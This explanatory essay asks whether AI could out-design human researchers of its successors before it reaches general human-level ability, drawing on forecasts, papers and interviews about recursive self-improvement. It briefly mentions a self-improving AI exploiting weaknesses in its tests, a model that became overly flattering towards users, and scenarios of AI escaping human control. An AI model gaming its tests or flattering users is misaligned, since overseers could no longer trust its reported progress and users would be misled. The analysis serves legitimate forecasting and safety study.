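# Whether AI systems could surpass humans at designing their successors before reaching human-level general ability

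## What the hypothesis claims and the terms it needs

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) employ researchers and engineers to design each new system, and AI systems already do some of that work. One hypothesis is that AI could become better than people at designing its successors before it reaches human-level general ability, while it is still worse than people at much other cognitive work. If that happened, progress towards general ability might speed up well before any machine could take over most office jobs.

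How plausible the hypothesis is depends on which tasks "designing" covers, which people the AI has to beat, and how much general ability counts as "human-level". People who argue about the hypothesis often define these terms differently.

### How a new model is made

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. These operations use billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Designers choose an architecture, a training objective and a body of data, then use computing power ("compute") to run an automatic procedure that finds good values for the parameters.

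The architecture is the kinds of layer in the network and how they connect. Most language models use the transformer, a 2017 design in which the network's representation of each word can draw on other words in the passage. The training objective is the score that the training procedure improves. In the first stage of training a language model, the objective measures how well the model predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the word that came next, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.1 when p is 90% and about 4.6 when p is 1%. After each batch of text, the procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty. In later stages, developers change the objective and use reinforcement learning. The model attempts maths problems or programming tasks, an automatic check or a human judge scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. The data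 are the text, code and images for the first stage, plus the tasks and checks for the later ones.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Better methods have also reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about threefold a year. The researchers credit this largely to many small changes that add up, and less to a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

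Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change will help, so they have to try it. *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on AI forecasts, describes an experiment as training a new model from scratch and checking whether the tweak improved it. Every experiment takes engineering work and compute, and researchers constantly run short of compute, so they start small. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, sketch a typical month at a leading company. Most of the compute goes into one big training run already under way, and several teams share the rest. Each team does one small training run a week, with miniature runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that do well go on to larger tests, and the best end up in the big run.

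Researchers use scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past runs that relate performance to compute, to estimate how a small result will carry over to a larger run. Small tests can reveal a lot. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his series Situational Awareness, points out that training the first transformer took only eight graphics chips and a few days. But Genewein and colleagues note cases in which simple scaling laws break down, so a change that works well at small scale can still help less than expected in a large run.

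Kokotajlo and Lifland divide this work into experiment implementation (writing the code, running it and monitoring it) and experiment selection (thinking of ideas, ranking them and interpreting the results). Skill at selection is called research taste. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from their research group, treats taste as how much value a researcher gets from each experiment, which could in principle be measured. An intern at a leading AI company told Aschenbrenner about spending months proposing experiments, to which a senior researcher would reply that they were unnecessary because he could already predict the result. Colleagues in the industry also told Aschenbrenner that avoiding silly bugs and running only the most informative experiments would save three to ten times the compute on most projects. These estimates are informal, but they show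 why two teams with the same chips can progress at very different speeds.

"Successor design" here means all the work that makes the next AI system better: the architecture, the training method, the data, and the experiments used to choose among them.

### What counts as human-level general ability

Human-level general ability means performing at least as well as skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. "Skilled people" can mean at least three things. Under the lowest standard, the AI does nearly every desk job about as well as the median person who holds it. Under a middle standard, it matches a trained expert in each field, for example by reading a scan as well as a competent radiologist and drafting a contract as well as a competent commercial lawyer. Under the highest standard, it equals the top people in virtually every field, which no human comes close to doing.

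The AI Futures Project uses "median professional", the lowest standard, to mean the median that would result if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the profession. That is probably a lower bar than the people who now do the job. Wording also has a large effect on forecasts. The group cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for general AI was 2047 when the question was about unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 when it was about the full automation of every occupation. The answers differ by 69 years, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation.

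An AI system can be superhuman at a single task without meeting any of these standards. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could do little besides play chess. DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to play the board game Go. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts that the system used no human games, played itself millions of times, and within days could defeat earlier versions that had already beaten the world's best players. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, often with close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement. No biologist can do this by inspection, yet AlphaFold lacks ordinary abilities that biologists have, such as planning a week's work.

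The hypothesis is therefore at least coherent, but designing a successor may not resemble playing Go. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games using little compute for each. A researcher deciding which idea deserves a week of scarce compute has no comparably clear measure of success. DeepMind's AlphaDev is somewhat closer to successor design, since it found faster sorting algorithms that programmers now use in real software. But Scientific American observes that people still set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as progress, and these tasks are a large share of successor design.

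### Weak and strong versions of the claim

The hypothesis can be almost trivial or very bold. Much of the difference comes from scope.

The narrowest version covers architecture alone: the AI proposes better network structures than people do. Such changes have produced real gains. Aschenbrenner's examples include residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A broader version covers the whole training recipe, meaning the architecture, the objective, the data and the many settings of a training run. One of those settings is how to divide compute between a larger model and more data, which researchers for a time decided by a poor rule. The broadest version covers the whole research programme, in which the AI also picks the questions, chooses the experiments, interprets the results and maintains the training infrastructure.

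An AI that surpassed people only at designing architectures would technically satisfy the hypothesis, but it would change fairly little. Most efficiency gains come from many small improvements, many of them outside the architecture, and people would still have to find those and decide what to pursue. To transform AI development, an AI would have to surpass people at the whole research programme.

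The hypothesis also depends on whom the AI has to beat. Outperforming one expert is the weakest test, because companies use teams to develop AI. A stronger test is outperforming the best human team, whose members cover one another's gaps. The hardest test is outperforming a team of people who use AI themselves, because an AI working alone must then be so good that human help adds nothing. In chess, for example, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer playing alone for some years after computers overtook the world champion. The comparison must also hold resources equal, since an AI that needs a hundred times the human team's compute has not been shown to design better.

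The standard of general ability matters just as much. Designing a successor is cognitive work, so an AI that equalled the best experts at every cognitive task would also equal the best AI researchers, and general ability could not come first. Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly reason that a superhuman coder cannot arrive later than a fully superhuman researcher, because coding is part of AI research. The order therefore follows almost from the definitions when general ability is measured against the best experts, and the claim is informative only if it includes a substantial gap between the two thresholds.

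If human-level general ability means matching the typical worker, either milestone could come first. An AI might do most desk jobs adequately for years while the best researchers were still better at designing AI. The hypothesis that AI will surpass those researchers across the whole programme of AI design before it can match an ordinary office worker is therefore a strong claim.

### From Good's "ultraintelligent machine" to the superhuman AI researcher

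The British statistician I. J. Good stated the underlying idea twice, with different conditions. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture to IBM, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine is "good enough", "it can be put to work designing an even better machine". He expected an "explosion" to follow. He did not specify what the machine had to be good enough at, and the sentence does not require it to surpass people in general. But he suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, which would make the transition very short.

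Six years later, Good tightened the condition. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that it could design better machines because "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities". Skill at design therefore follows from general superiority. Later writers usually quote this version, which does not cover a machine that excels at design but lags elsewhere.

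Around 2000 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI", whose definition does not follow that order. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Seed AI*, a seed AI rewrites its own source code without human intervention. It would probably start with "a minimal intelligence" and reach human-equivalent or better reasoning only after many rounds of rewriting. The entry classes it as a general intelligence from the start, though one far below human level. The definition requires that the program can improve itself unaided, which it might do even while human engineers remained better designers.

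The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different measure, the "crossover", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, notes for a reading group on the book, quotes his definition of it as the point beyond which the system's "further improvement is mainly driven by the system's own actions", with work by others contributing less. Bostrom's sketch of an AI's rise places the crossover after a "human baseline", the level of a representative adult, but the definition doesn't require that order. The crossover depends on shares of the work and doesn't directly measure skill, so a million mediocre automated researchers might carry an AI past it while the best human still had better judgement than any of them.

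By 2024 the emphasis had shifted to whether machines might take over AI research before other jobs. Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness, "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." He thought that automating robotics and laboratory biology, for example, could wait. The AI Futures Project then defined milestones for this idea, two of which matter most for the hypothesis.

The design threshold is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose definition has changed. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland required an AI that does the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. The AI Futures Project dropped both multipliers that December. Under its new definition, an AI placed in a present-day company must meet two conditions to qualify as an SAR. With 1% of the company's compute,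 it must match the research taste of a staff whose members are all as good as the top researcher. With 5%, it must also be able to take over all the coding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the threshold more simply as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

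In the terms used above, that compares AI with the best human team on the whole research programme. It leaves out the hardest rival, people who use AI. The December text describes a SAR as making all human researchers obsolete, but beating people without AI does not prove that people with AI contribute nothing.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is the general threshold. The AI Futures Project defines it as AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", which is the best-expert standard. The accompanying test requires the AI to be able to automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. The test is easier than the definition in one respect, because the AI could presumably pass by working as well as the people who now hold those jobs, few of whom are the best in their field.

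The modern form of the hypothesis is that a SAR will arrive before a TED-AI. In the interval, AI would outperform the best human team at designing AI, but top specialists in some other fields would still outperform AI. Lifland and colleagues expect this sequence, with a SAR likely in 2027 and a 35–65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028. This version makes only a moderate claim about general ability, because it leaves open whether AI will already match the typical worker when a SAR arrives. The length of the interval is hard to estimate from the group's model, because the model derives its milestones for general ability from progress in AI research, using a conversion that the AI Futures Project itself describes as very rough.

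## The case that AI will master AI research first

People who expect AI to overtake AI researchers early usually argue that this job is unusually easy for AI to learn, or that AI companies will try unusually hard to teach it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about automating AI research, notes that leading companies increasingly use AI systems in their research, and that some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming. Heavy use alone does not show that AI will master AI research before other cognitive work, since AI could be spreading just as quickly through accounting or law.

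People who expect AI to master AI research before reaching human-level general ability make five main arguments: the work is digital, computers can score many of its results, AI companies have the data and motive to automate it, those companies can run many fast copies of a model, and people may be poor at designing AI.

### AI research needs no body

An AI system without a robot body can take over only jobs that people do entirely at a computer. AI research is one of these jobs, so slow progress in robotics or laboratory automation will not delay its automation.

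In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the job of an AI researcher "fairly straightforward, in the grand scheme of things". *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, adds that much of this work is software engineering, at which AI models are reaching high levels of human competence.

The premise is mostly true, and it sets AI research apart from many other sciences, which require physical work such as preparing tissue samples. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett went through 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important.

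AI research needs no body, so AI could master it before it can run a biology laboratory or repair a boiler. But many other jobs need no body either, including translation, bookkeeping and most legal drafting, so this is no reason to expect AI research to come before other desk jobs. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to automate many routine jobs first. Human-level general ability also covers only cognitive work, so an AI could reach it without any skill at robotics.

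Aschenbrenner doesn't claim a long gap either. He argues that automating "just AI research" would be enough to set off rapid progress, but he also thinks current trends are leading to AI that could work remotely in almost any job and match the smartest people.

### Computers can score many of the results

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt quickly and cheaply. Many AI research tasks can be scored this way. If companies train models on these tasks, the models should improve faster at AI research than at work that only a person can judge.

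In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explained how a company could train a model to do AI research. In his example, the company gives its model eight AI chips and asks it to train a much smaller model, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The larger model can change the small one's architecture, settings or training procedure. A program measures how well the small model performs, and reinforcement learning rewards the larger model for changes that help. The company can then write many variants of the task, such as training image classifiers or video generators.

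Greenblatt thinks this work suits training even better than mathematics does in some ways. Someone trying to train a model twice as fast can see when they are halfway there, while a half-finished proof may give no sign of whether it will succeed. Improvements in machine learning also tend to add up without interfering with each other.

AI models have quickly become better at speeding up AI training code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the result depends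 heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs would not speed up by the same amount. Making an experiment run faster is also only a small part of designing a better model.

The tasks that are easy to score may not be the ones that matter most. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Greenblatt, gave the example of scaling laws. Their discovery eventually led to measurable gains, because it helped companies train better large models. But first somebody had to ask how model size and data should grow together, and design a series of training runs to find out. A model rewarded for quick gains on one small network would get little practice at this.

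The AI researcher Nathan Lambert raised a related problem in the comments on his newsletter, Interconnects. A model that produces enough ideas will produce some good ones, but they are useless if the model cannot identify them.

Greenblatt, who wrote a long reply to Lambert's post, thinks companies could train this skill too. They could reward a model when one of its research insights improves performance, at least in small experiments. They could also train it to predict the results of training runs. He also hopes that skills will carry over from tasks with clear scores to tasks without them, and he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects this transfer to be "pretty good, but not amazing".

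If he is right, AI could surpass people at improving an architecture or a training recipe in small experiments well before it surpasses them at running a whole research programme. But work in mathematics and ordinary programming is also easy to score, so AI might master those fields at about the same time as AI research.

### AI companies have the data and the motive

AI models improve most at work for which their developers have good data and a strong incentive. AI companies have plenty of data about AI research, and they gain directly from automating it. Their models should therefore become better at AI research than at other work of similar difficulty.

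*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario, describes a company called OpenBrain whose new model is "good at many things but great at helping with AI research". The scenario gives three reasons: the company focuses on these skills, it can train the model on its own large body of code, and programs can easily check code. The same model is bad at simple but long tasks, such as beating a video game it has not played before. The scenario illustrates the uneven abilities that the hypothesis predicts, but it is not evidence for them because it is fiction.

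Aschenbrenner adds that the people who train AI models know AI research very well. An AI company that wants to automate radiology needs radiologists to explain what good work looks like, but its own researchers can judge AI research themselves. Automating their work can also help the company move faster than its competitors.

The motive may be weaker than this suggests, because most customers want help with other work. Erdil and Barnett point out that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research and development labour. They expect AI companies to earn more from systems that can browse the web and operate office software.

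AI companies are already paying for this kind of training. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, some firms build copies of websites such as DoorDash, a food delivery service, so that AI agents can practise using them. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies, often at about $20,000 each. The total is somewhere between $2 million and $20 million, a small amount for OpenAI. The purchases show that the company wants its models to do everyday work, but not that it wants this more than automated research.

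The data advantage is also uneven. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that code is plentiful and easy to evaluate, while decisions about which experiments to run are harder. Much of the reasoning behind those decisions may never be recorded. For example, the senior researcher in Aschenbrenner's anecdote might struggle to write down how they could predict the results of an intern's experiments.

Even so, data and motive give a reason to expect AI to automate AI research before other desk jobs, but only by a modest margin. Ryan Greenblatt told Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, that he expects AI to fully automate AI research before it can do every human job. But he thinks AI might be able to replace Patel's video editors around the same time it automates AI research.

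### Many fast copies could outproduce a better team

Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, and the copies can work all day at more than human speed. Research progress depends partly on how much work goes into it, so a large group of copies might achieve more than the best human team, even if no copy has better ideas than the best human researcher.

Situational Awareness roughly estimates how large this group could be. Aschenbrenner assumed that tens of millions of AI chips would be available by 2027 and calculated that, at 2024 prices, they could produce about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) an hour. He supposed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. Dividing a trillion by 6,000 gives somewhat under 200 million human equivalents, and setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves roughly 100 million.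 A company could instead run about a million copies at 100 times human speed. But the calculation counts every token equally, so it doesn't account for the quality of the copies' thinking.

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to estimate how much faster a leading company's research would go if it replaced each employee with a digital copy who works 30 times as fast. The company's total compute would stay the same, so each copy would get only a thirtieth as much per hour it worked. Using small informal polls, they guessed that having less compute would cut progress per hour worked to about 22% of normal. The company would then progress at about 7 times its original pace (30 × 0.22).

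They estimated that 30 times as many copies would increase the pace by only another factor of 3, because the copies would share the same chips. They also guessed that the total would fall to between 25% and 95% of its value because copies of one model have the same blind spots. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 5 to 20 times the human pace, even if no copy is a better researcher than the person it replaced.

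This estimate starts with copies as good as the company's existing staff, so it does not show that a crowd of weaker researchers would succeed. A large workforce with poor judgement can waste scarce compute faster than a small one. Greenblatt said in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that AI could already compete with mediocre machine learning researchers, but that they are not very helpful. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher, compared with everyone being as good as its median researcher. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, with better choice of experiments alone making research 3.25 times faster.

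A group of AI agents has outperformed people on at least one research problem. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, agents running on its Claude models investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

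The agents designed every experiment and shared findings with each other, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. If the two people worked ordinary hours, the agents had about ten times as much working time. Their result also did not transfer cleanly to the larger models in Anthropic's products, so some of the gain was probably specific to the test.

Compute is the most serious obstacle to this argument. Aschenbrenner describes an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who points out that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, but perhaps a thousand people inside AI companies produce most of the progress in leading models. Bradbury's explanation is that the academics don't have enough compute, and a million AI researchers sharing one company's chips could have the same problem.

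Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on unrelated questions, don't know the companies' unpublished methods, and cannot work at 100 times human speed. These differences weaken the comparison, but they don't establish how much a company would gain from more researchers with the same compute, and the argument depends on the size of that gain.

If the argument succeeds, it supports superhuman output without superhuman insight. AI might then pass Bostrom's crossover without being a superhuman AI researcher.

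### People may be poor designers of AI

AI might need only modest skill to surpass people at designing neural networks, because people may not be very good at it. No one can follow by eye what billions of parameters are doing, and people have been designing large networks for only a short time. One participant in an online discussion sets the threshold at 1.01 times human skill, but accepts that the AI would need a larger advantage to cover its running costs.

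The history of the field gives this argument some support. Aschenbrenner calls several major breakthroughs "straightforward and hacky". One was normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers of a network to make training more stable. Greenblatt similarly called machine learning "shallow" compared with mathematics on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said a person can understand scaling laws quickly, while the most important mathematical concepts take much longer to learn.

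He also thinks researchers could have gotten interesting mathematical results from GPT-3, a 2020 model, by using reinforcement learning to train it to reason in steps. They got such results only years later, with much stronger models. If people overlooked an available improvement for that long, AI might find others that they are overlooking now.

But an idea that is easy to explain can still be hard to find. Many researchers were already trying to make models reason in 2022, so Patel asked why progress had not been faster if intelligence was all it took. Greenblatt answered that bugs, technical details and a lack of compute had slowed them down. This suggests that researchers had plenty of insight but needed better execution, which AI may be able to supply. Patel also suspected that people will have found most of the simple improvements by 2030, and that the remaining ones will be more like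 problems at the frontier of mathematics. Greenblatt said this could be right, but he expects good intuition about experiments to matter more than deep theory.

Even if the best researchers are far below the theoretical limit, they could still be hard to beat. Kokotajlo and Lifland think research taste can improve far beyond the human level, partly because top researchers are so much better than typical ones. But that difference also implies that a system with typical research taste would have to improve a lot to match the top researchers.

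The figure of 1.01 also describes a model made 1% more efficient, not an AI with 1.01 times human skill at designing models. If methods improve threefold a year, as the Google DeepMind researchers estimate, people in the field already find another 1% about every three days. To be a better designer, the AI would have to find improvements faster than they do with the same compute.

This argument works best for architecture and training settings, where an automatic search can try combinations that no person would think of. Even there, one commenter on Interconnects doubts it because of neural architecture search's disappointing record. The argument is much less convincing for a whole research programme, in which people have to decide what to search for.

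### Whether research taste will follow

AI that writes and runs experiments better than anyone could still be worse than people at choosing them. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would take to close this gap without AI help or more compute. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one, because the same planning skills might serve both jobs. They gave a 55% chance that the AI would lack some skills because its training tasks had not taught them. People would then need to build better tasks, which might take 1 to 15 years. They gave the remaining 30% to cases where researchers would have to solve a new scientific problem, such as how to train a model without clear right answers. They thought this would take about 2 to 15 years.

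In his reply on Interconnects, Greenblatt similarly estimated 3 to 10 years and rejected a figure like 30. He noted that the field took only about ten years to get from AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, to GPT-4. He acknowledged that much of that progress came from growing compute, which makes it a weak guide to what researchers could do with a fixed supply. Lambert doubted the estimate because he thinks the areas where models are now improving do not necessarily lead to better scientific reasoning and intuition.

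Anthropic suggests that AI may acquire research taste after lacking it for a while, as it did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. But models have far more examples of jokes to learn from than of decisions about large training runs. Anthropic also acknowledges that more compute and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that before people delegate, they need to be confident both that a worker is skilled and that the worker can act independently in line with their intentions. He observes that researchers are handing AI larger and more important pieces of work. This shows growing trust in AI to carry out tasks, but not necessarily to choose them.

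Aschenbrenner expects AI's abilities to stay uneven for a time. He thinks that when AI reaches human level at the hardest part of AI research, it will already be far above human level at easier parts such as coding. He guesses that the last part to be automated might delay full automation by a couple of years.

Progress could speed up before AI develops good research taste, or even if it never does. Anthropic describes a future in which its researchers spend most of their time choosing directions while Claude does nearly everything else. People working with AI would then still do better research than AI alone, so AI would transform the design of its successors without surpassing people at it.

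## The case that designing successors requires general ability

In some surveys, experts expect AI research to be automated later than most other work. Several researchers think it might be, because they believe designing a successor takes broad judgement and wide knowledge. If it does, an AI that did it better than people would already have human-level general ability, or be very close to it.

These sceptics have to show that the abilities AI lacks for AI research are the same ones it lacks for other cognitive work. Showing that AI research is hard to automate isn't enough. If AI lacked some skill that only AI researchers need, that would delay automated design but not the automation of other work.

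People who think designing successors requires general ability make four main arguments: research often has no score to aim for, improving a model's ability in a field takes knowledge of that field, intelligence depends on its surroundings and culture, and research relies on people, institutions and hardware.

### Open-ended research has no given score

In the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observes that AI is still much better at work that a program can check than at other work. Speed and efficiency are easy to check, and he thinks AI might soon improve them greatly. But nobody understands human creativity well enough to write a clear test for it, so companies have no obvious way to reward it in training.

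Narayanan describes two things a company might mean if it announced that its AI had built a successor. A language model might have suggested many small changes to the architecture or the data, while a program tested them and kept the ones that helped. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning an automated search for good training settings. At the other extreme, AI might have replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI. An AI could do the first with little general ability, so his argument counts against the hypothesis only if "design" means the whole research programme.

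Nathan Lambert describes this unscored work in the Interconnects post that drew Greenblatt's reply. Researchers look through data, build intuitions and sometimes launch a training run on a hunch. They also work on goals that are easy to measure, such as lowering the model's prediction error, but Lambert doesn't think these currently limit progress. He doubts that pursuing such goals would have led anyone to try training GPT-3. While building a model called Tülu 3, his own team added a small set of machine-written examples of following instructions and found, by luck, that the model also got better at maths and reasoning.

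The record so far gives the sceptics some support. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says that years of attempts to have AI models improve new AI systems have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, replies in the same article that companies are now much closer to such leaps. He points to Anthropic's charts, which show AI doing more and more of the company's research. But the charts don't settle the disagreement, because AI could do most of the tasks without having any of the big ideas.

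Minor improvements might also be enough, since small changes seem to account for most recent efficiency gains. An AI that found them faster than people do could be the better designer in most years, even if it would never have thought of the transformer.

Greenblatt thinks AI could learn research judgement either from direct training or by carrying it over from tasks with clear scores. The order of the two milestones depends heavily on which of these works. If companies train this judgement directly on records of their own experiments, an AI might become very good at choosing experiments but remain poor at judging anything else. If judgement instead carries over from coding to research, it will probably carry over to law and management too. AI would then reach general ability at about the same time as it overtook AI researchers.

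### Improving a model in a field means recognising good work there

AI companies want their next model to be better at law, biology and conversation as well as programming, and someone has to build data and tests for each. Suppose an AI designer that knows nothing about contracts tries to improve a model's legal drafting. It needs example contracts, drafting tasks and a way to grade the answers. If it can't tell a sound clause from one that merely reads well, it will reward both, and the model will learn to write contracts that look right whether or not they are. To avoid this, the designer seems to need some competence in every field where the model is supposed to improve.

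Small changes in training can spoil a model's conversation, for example. Lambert mentions OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became too flattering towards its users, and doubts that an AI supervisor would notice this kind of problem. He also says language models are "not much better than humans" at judging between answers, but that is a weak objection to the hypothesis, since an AI designer only has to judge slightly better than people do.

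Some of the work is even further from programming. The Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) lists several of the specialist jobs involved in building a model, including finding new sources of data and checking that the finished model is safe. It gives negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers as an example of a task that AI may not manage for some time.

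However, designers can improve an ability that they don't have themselves. DeepMind's researchers could build AlphaGo Zero without being able to judge its moves, because the rules of Go determine who has won. It is harder to build a system that drafts good contracts without being able to judge them, because a bad clause may cause no trouble for years.

The first stage of training a language model also avoids much of the need for broad knowledge. The penalty for a poor prediction is calculated the same way whether the next word comes from a contract, a biology paper or a chat. A designer who finds an architecture that predicts text better can therefore improve the model in many fields without knowing much about any of them. Broad knowledge is needed mainly in later stages, when someone has to judge whole answers.

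Companies can buy much of that judgement. Lambert says they pay from thousands to millions of dollars for training data that looks almost identical to popular tests. An AI designer with a budget could hire lawyers to write and grade legal tasks. It could also have a stronger model generate examples for a weaker one, but this helps less when the aim is to build the strongest model yet.

Tests that a designer buys can mislead it if it doesn't understand the work being tested. Owen Hughes, in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026), notes that researchers would need a reliable way to tell whether a self-improving AI was becoming more capable or just exploiting weaknesses in its tests. A designer that knew some law could read a few of the contracts to see whether they had improved, while one that knew none could only order another test.

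### Would a designer with enough breadth already be general?

No human designer is an expert in every field either. Human teams improve their models at law by hiring lawyers, and an AI designer could do the same. It would still have to decide which fields matter, find competent experts, notice when they do careless work and check that higher scores mean better work. This takes a little knowledge of many fields, much as an encyclopaedia's commissioning editor must know enough about each subject to choose good contributors.

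An AI like this would not be a TED-AI, because it couldn't replace the experts it hired. It could still be a superhuman AI researcher, since that milestone doesn't require skill at law or biology. The moderate version of the hypothesis therefore remains possible.

The strong version, in which AI surpasses the best AI researchers before it can match an ordinary office worker, is harder to defend, because an AI that could hire and supervise experts in dozens of fields could probably also do many ordinary desk jobs.

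The need for breadth is much greater if the AI has to work without human experts. It would then have to grade legal work as well as a good lawyer, biology as well as a good biologist, and so on. People can often spot faults in work they couldn't have produced, so an AI that could grade this well might not be as good at doing the work. But an AI that could grade expert work in virtually every field would probably be close to a TED-AI. If designing a successor required this, the hypothesis would be false almost by definition.

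That is a much higher standard than human teams meet, because they routinely rely on outside experts. The result would also depend on what counts as one AI. A company might combine a narrow AI designer with separate AI graders for law, biology and other fields, so that the whole collection could be general even though the designer was not.

### Intelligence draws on its surroundings and culture

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made a more sweeping argument in a 2017 essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length and answered it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published.

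Chollet argued that all intelligence is specialised. An octopus's intelligence is suited to being an octopus, and he questioned whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also argued that human intelligence depends on culture, because children who grow up without it don't develop normal human abilities. In his view, most of our problem-solving ability lies in civilisation, including its books, computers and institutions. No individual person can build an AI greater than themselves, and he thought no individual AI would be able to either.

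To support the claim about specialisation, Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied with an example about a coin that may be biased. Someone who starts with no idea of the bias and then sees M heads and N tails can use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance that the next flip is heads:

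(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the next flip a 151/227 chance of heads, or about 67%. If every sequence of flips were equally likely, this rule would do no better than guessing 50% each time. But it does well whenever the coin has a steady bias, whatever that bias is. A person can do better by spotting a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only give heads a chance of about a third on each flip. So some methods are more general than others in a world with regular patterns, even though none works in every possible world.

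Chollet's claim about specialisation also doesn't fit well with the idea that designing AI requires general ability. If all intelligence is specialised, designing AI is another speciality, and a machine might master it as AlphaGo Zero mastered Go. Chollet was criticising a scenario in which an AI with slightly superhuman general ability starts to improve itself. That scenario is close to Good's 1965 version and already assumes that general ability comes first.

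His point about culture is more useful to the sceptics, because good ideas in AI research may come from other fields. Yudkowsky replied that no person could reinvent all of Go strategy alone and then beat the best players, but AlphaGo Zero did so in three days. He saw no sharp line between that and an AI teaching itself to do science, although he accepted that someone might find one. Lambert's post suggests a possible one, since Go is a closed world and AI research is not.

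Language models do start with culture, however, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain describes two views of these models. Some people think they mostly match patterns in past work and are poorly suited to conceptual leaps. Others think the models have absorbed enough human ideas to quickly build and evaluate AI systems unlike themselves. If the second view is right, lack of culture won't stop AI from designing its successors. But a model trained on so much writing also learns about law, medicine and history, so it is less likely to be skilled only at designing AI.

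Yudkowsky also doubted that an AI would need the combined intelligence of a whole civilisation. He pointed to an online chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people, who coordinated their moves with help from four chess masters. He took this as evidence that people combine their thinking inefficiently, so a single AI might need far less brainpower than the group it competed with. But one chess game is weak evidence about AI research, and Kasparov had learned from the same chess culture as his opponents.

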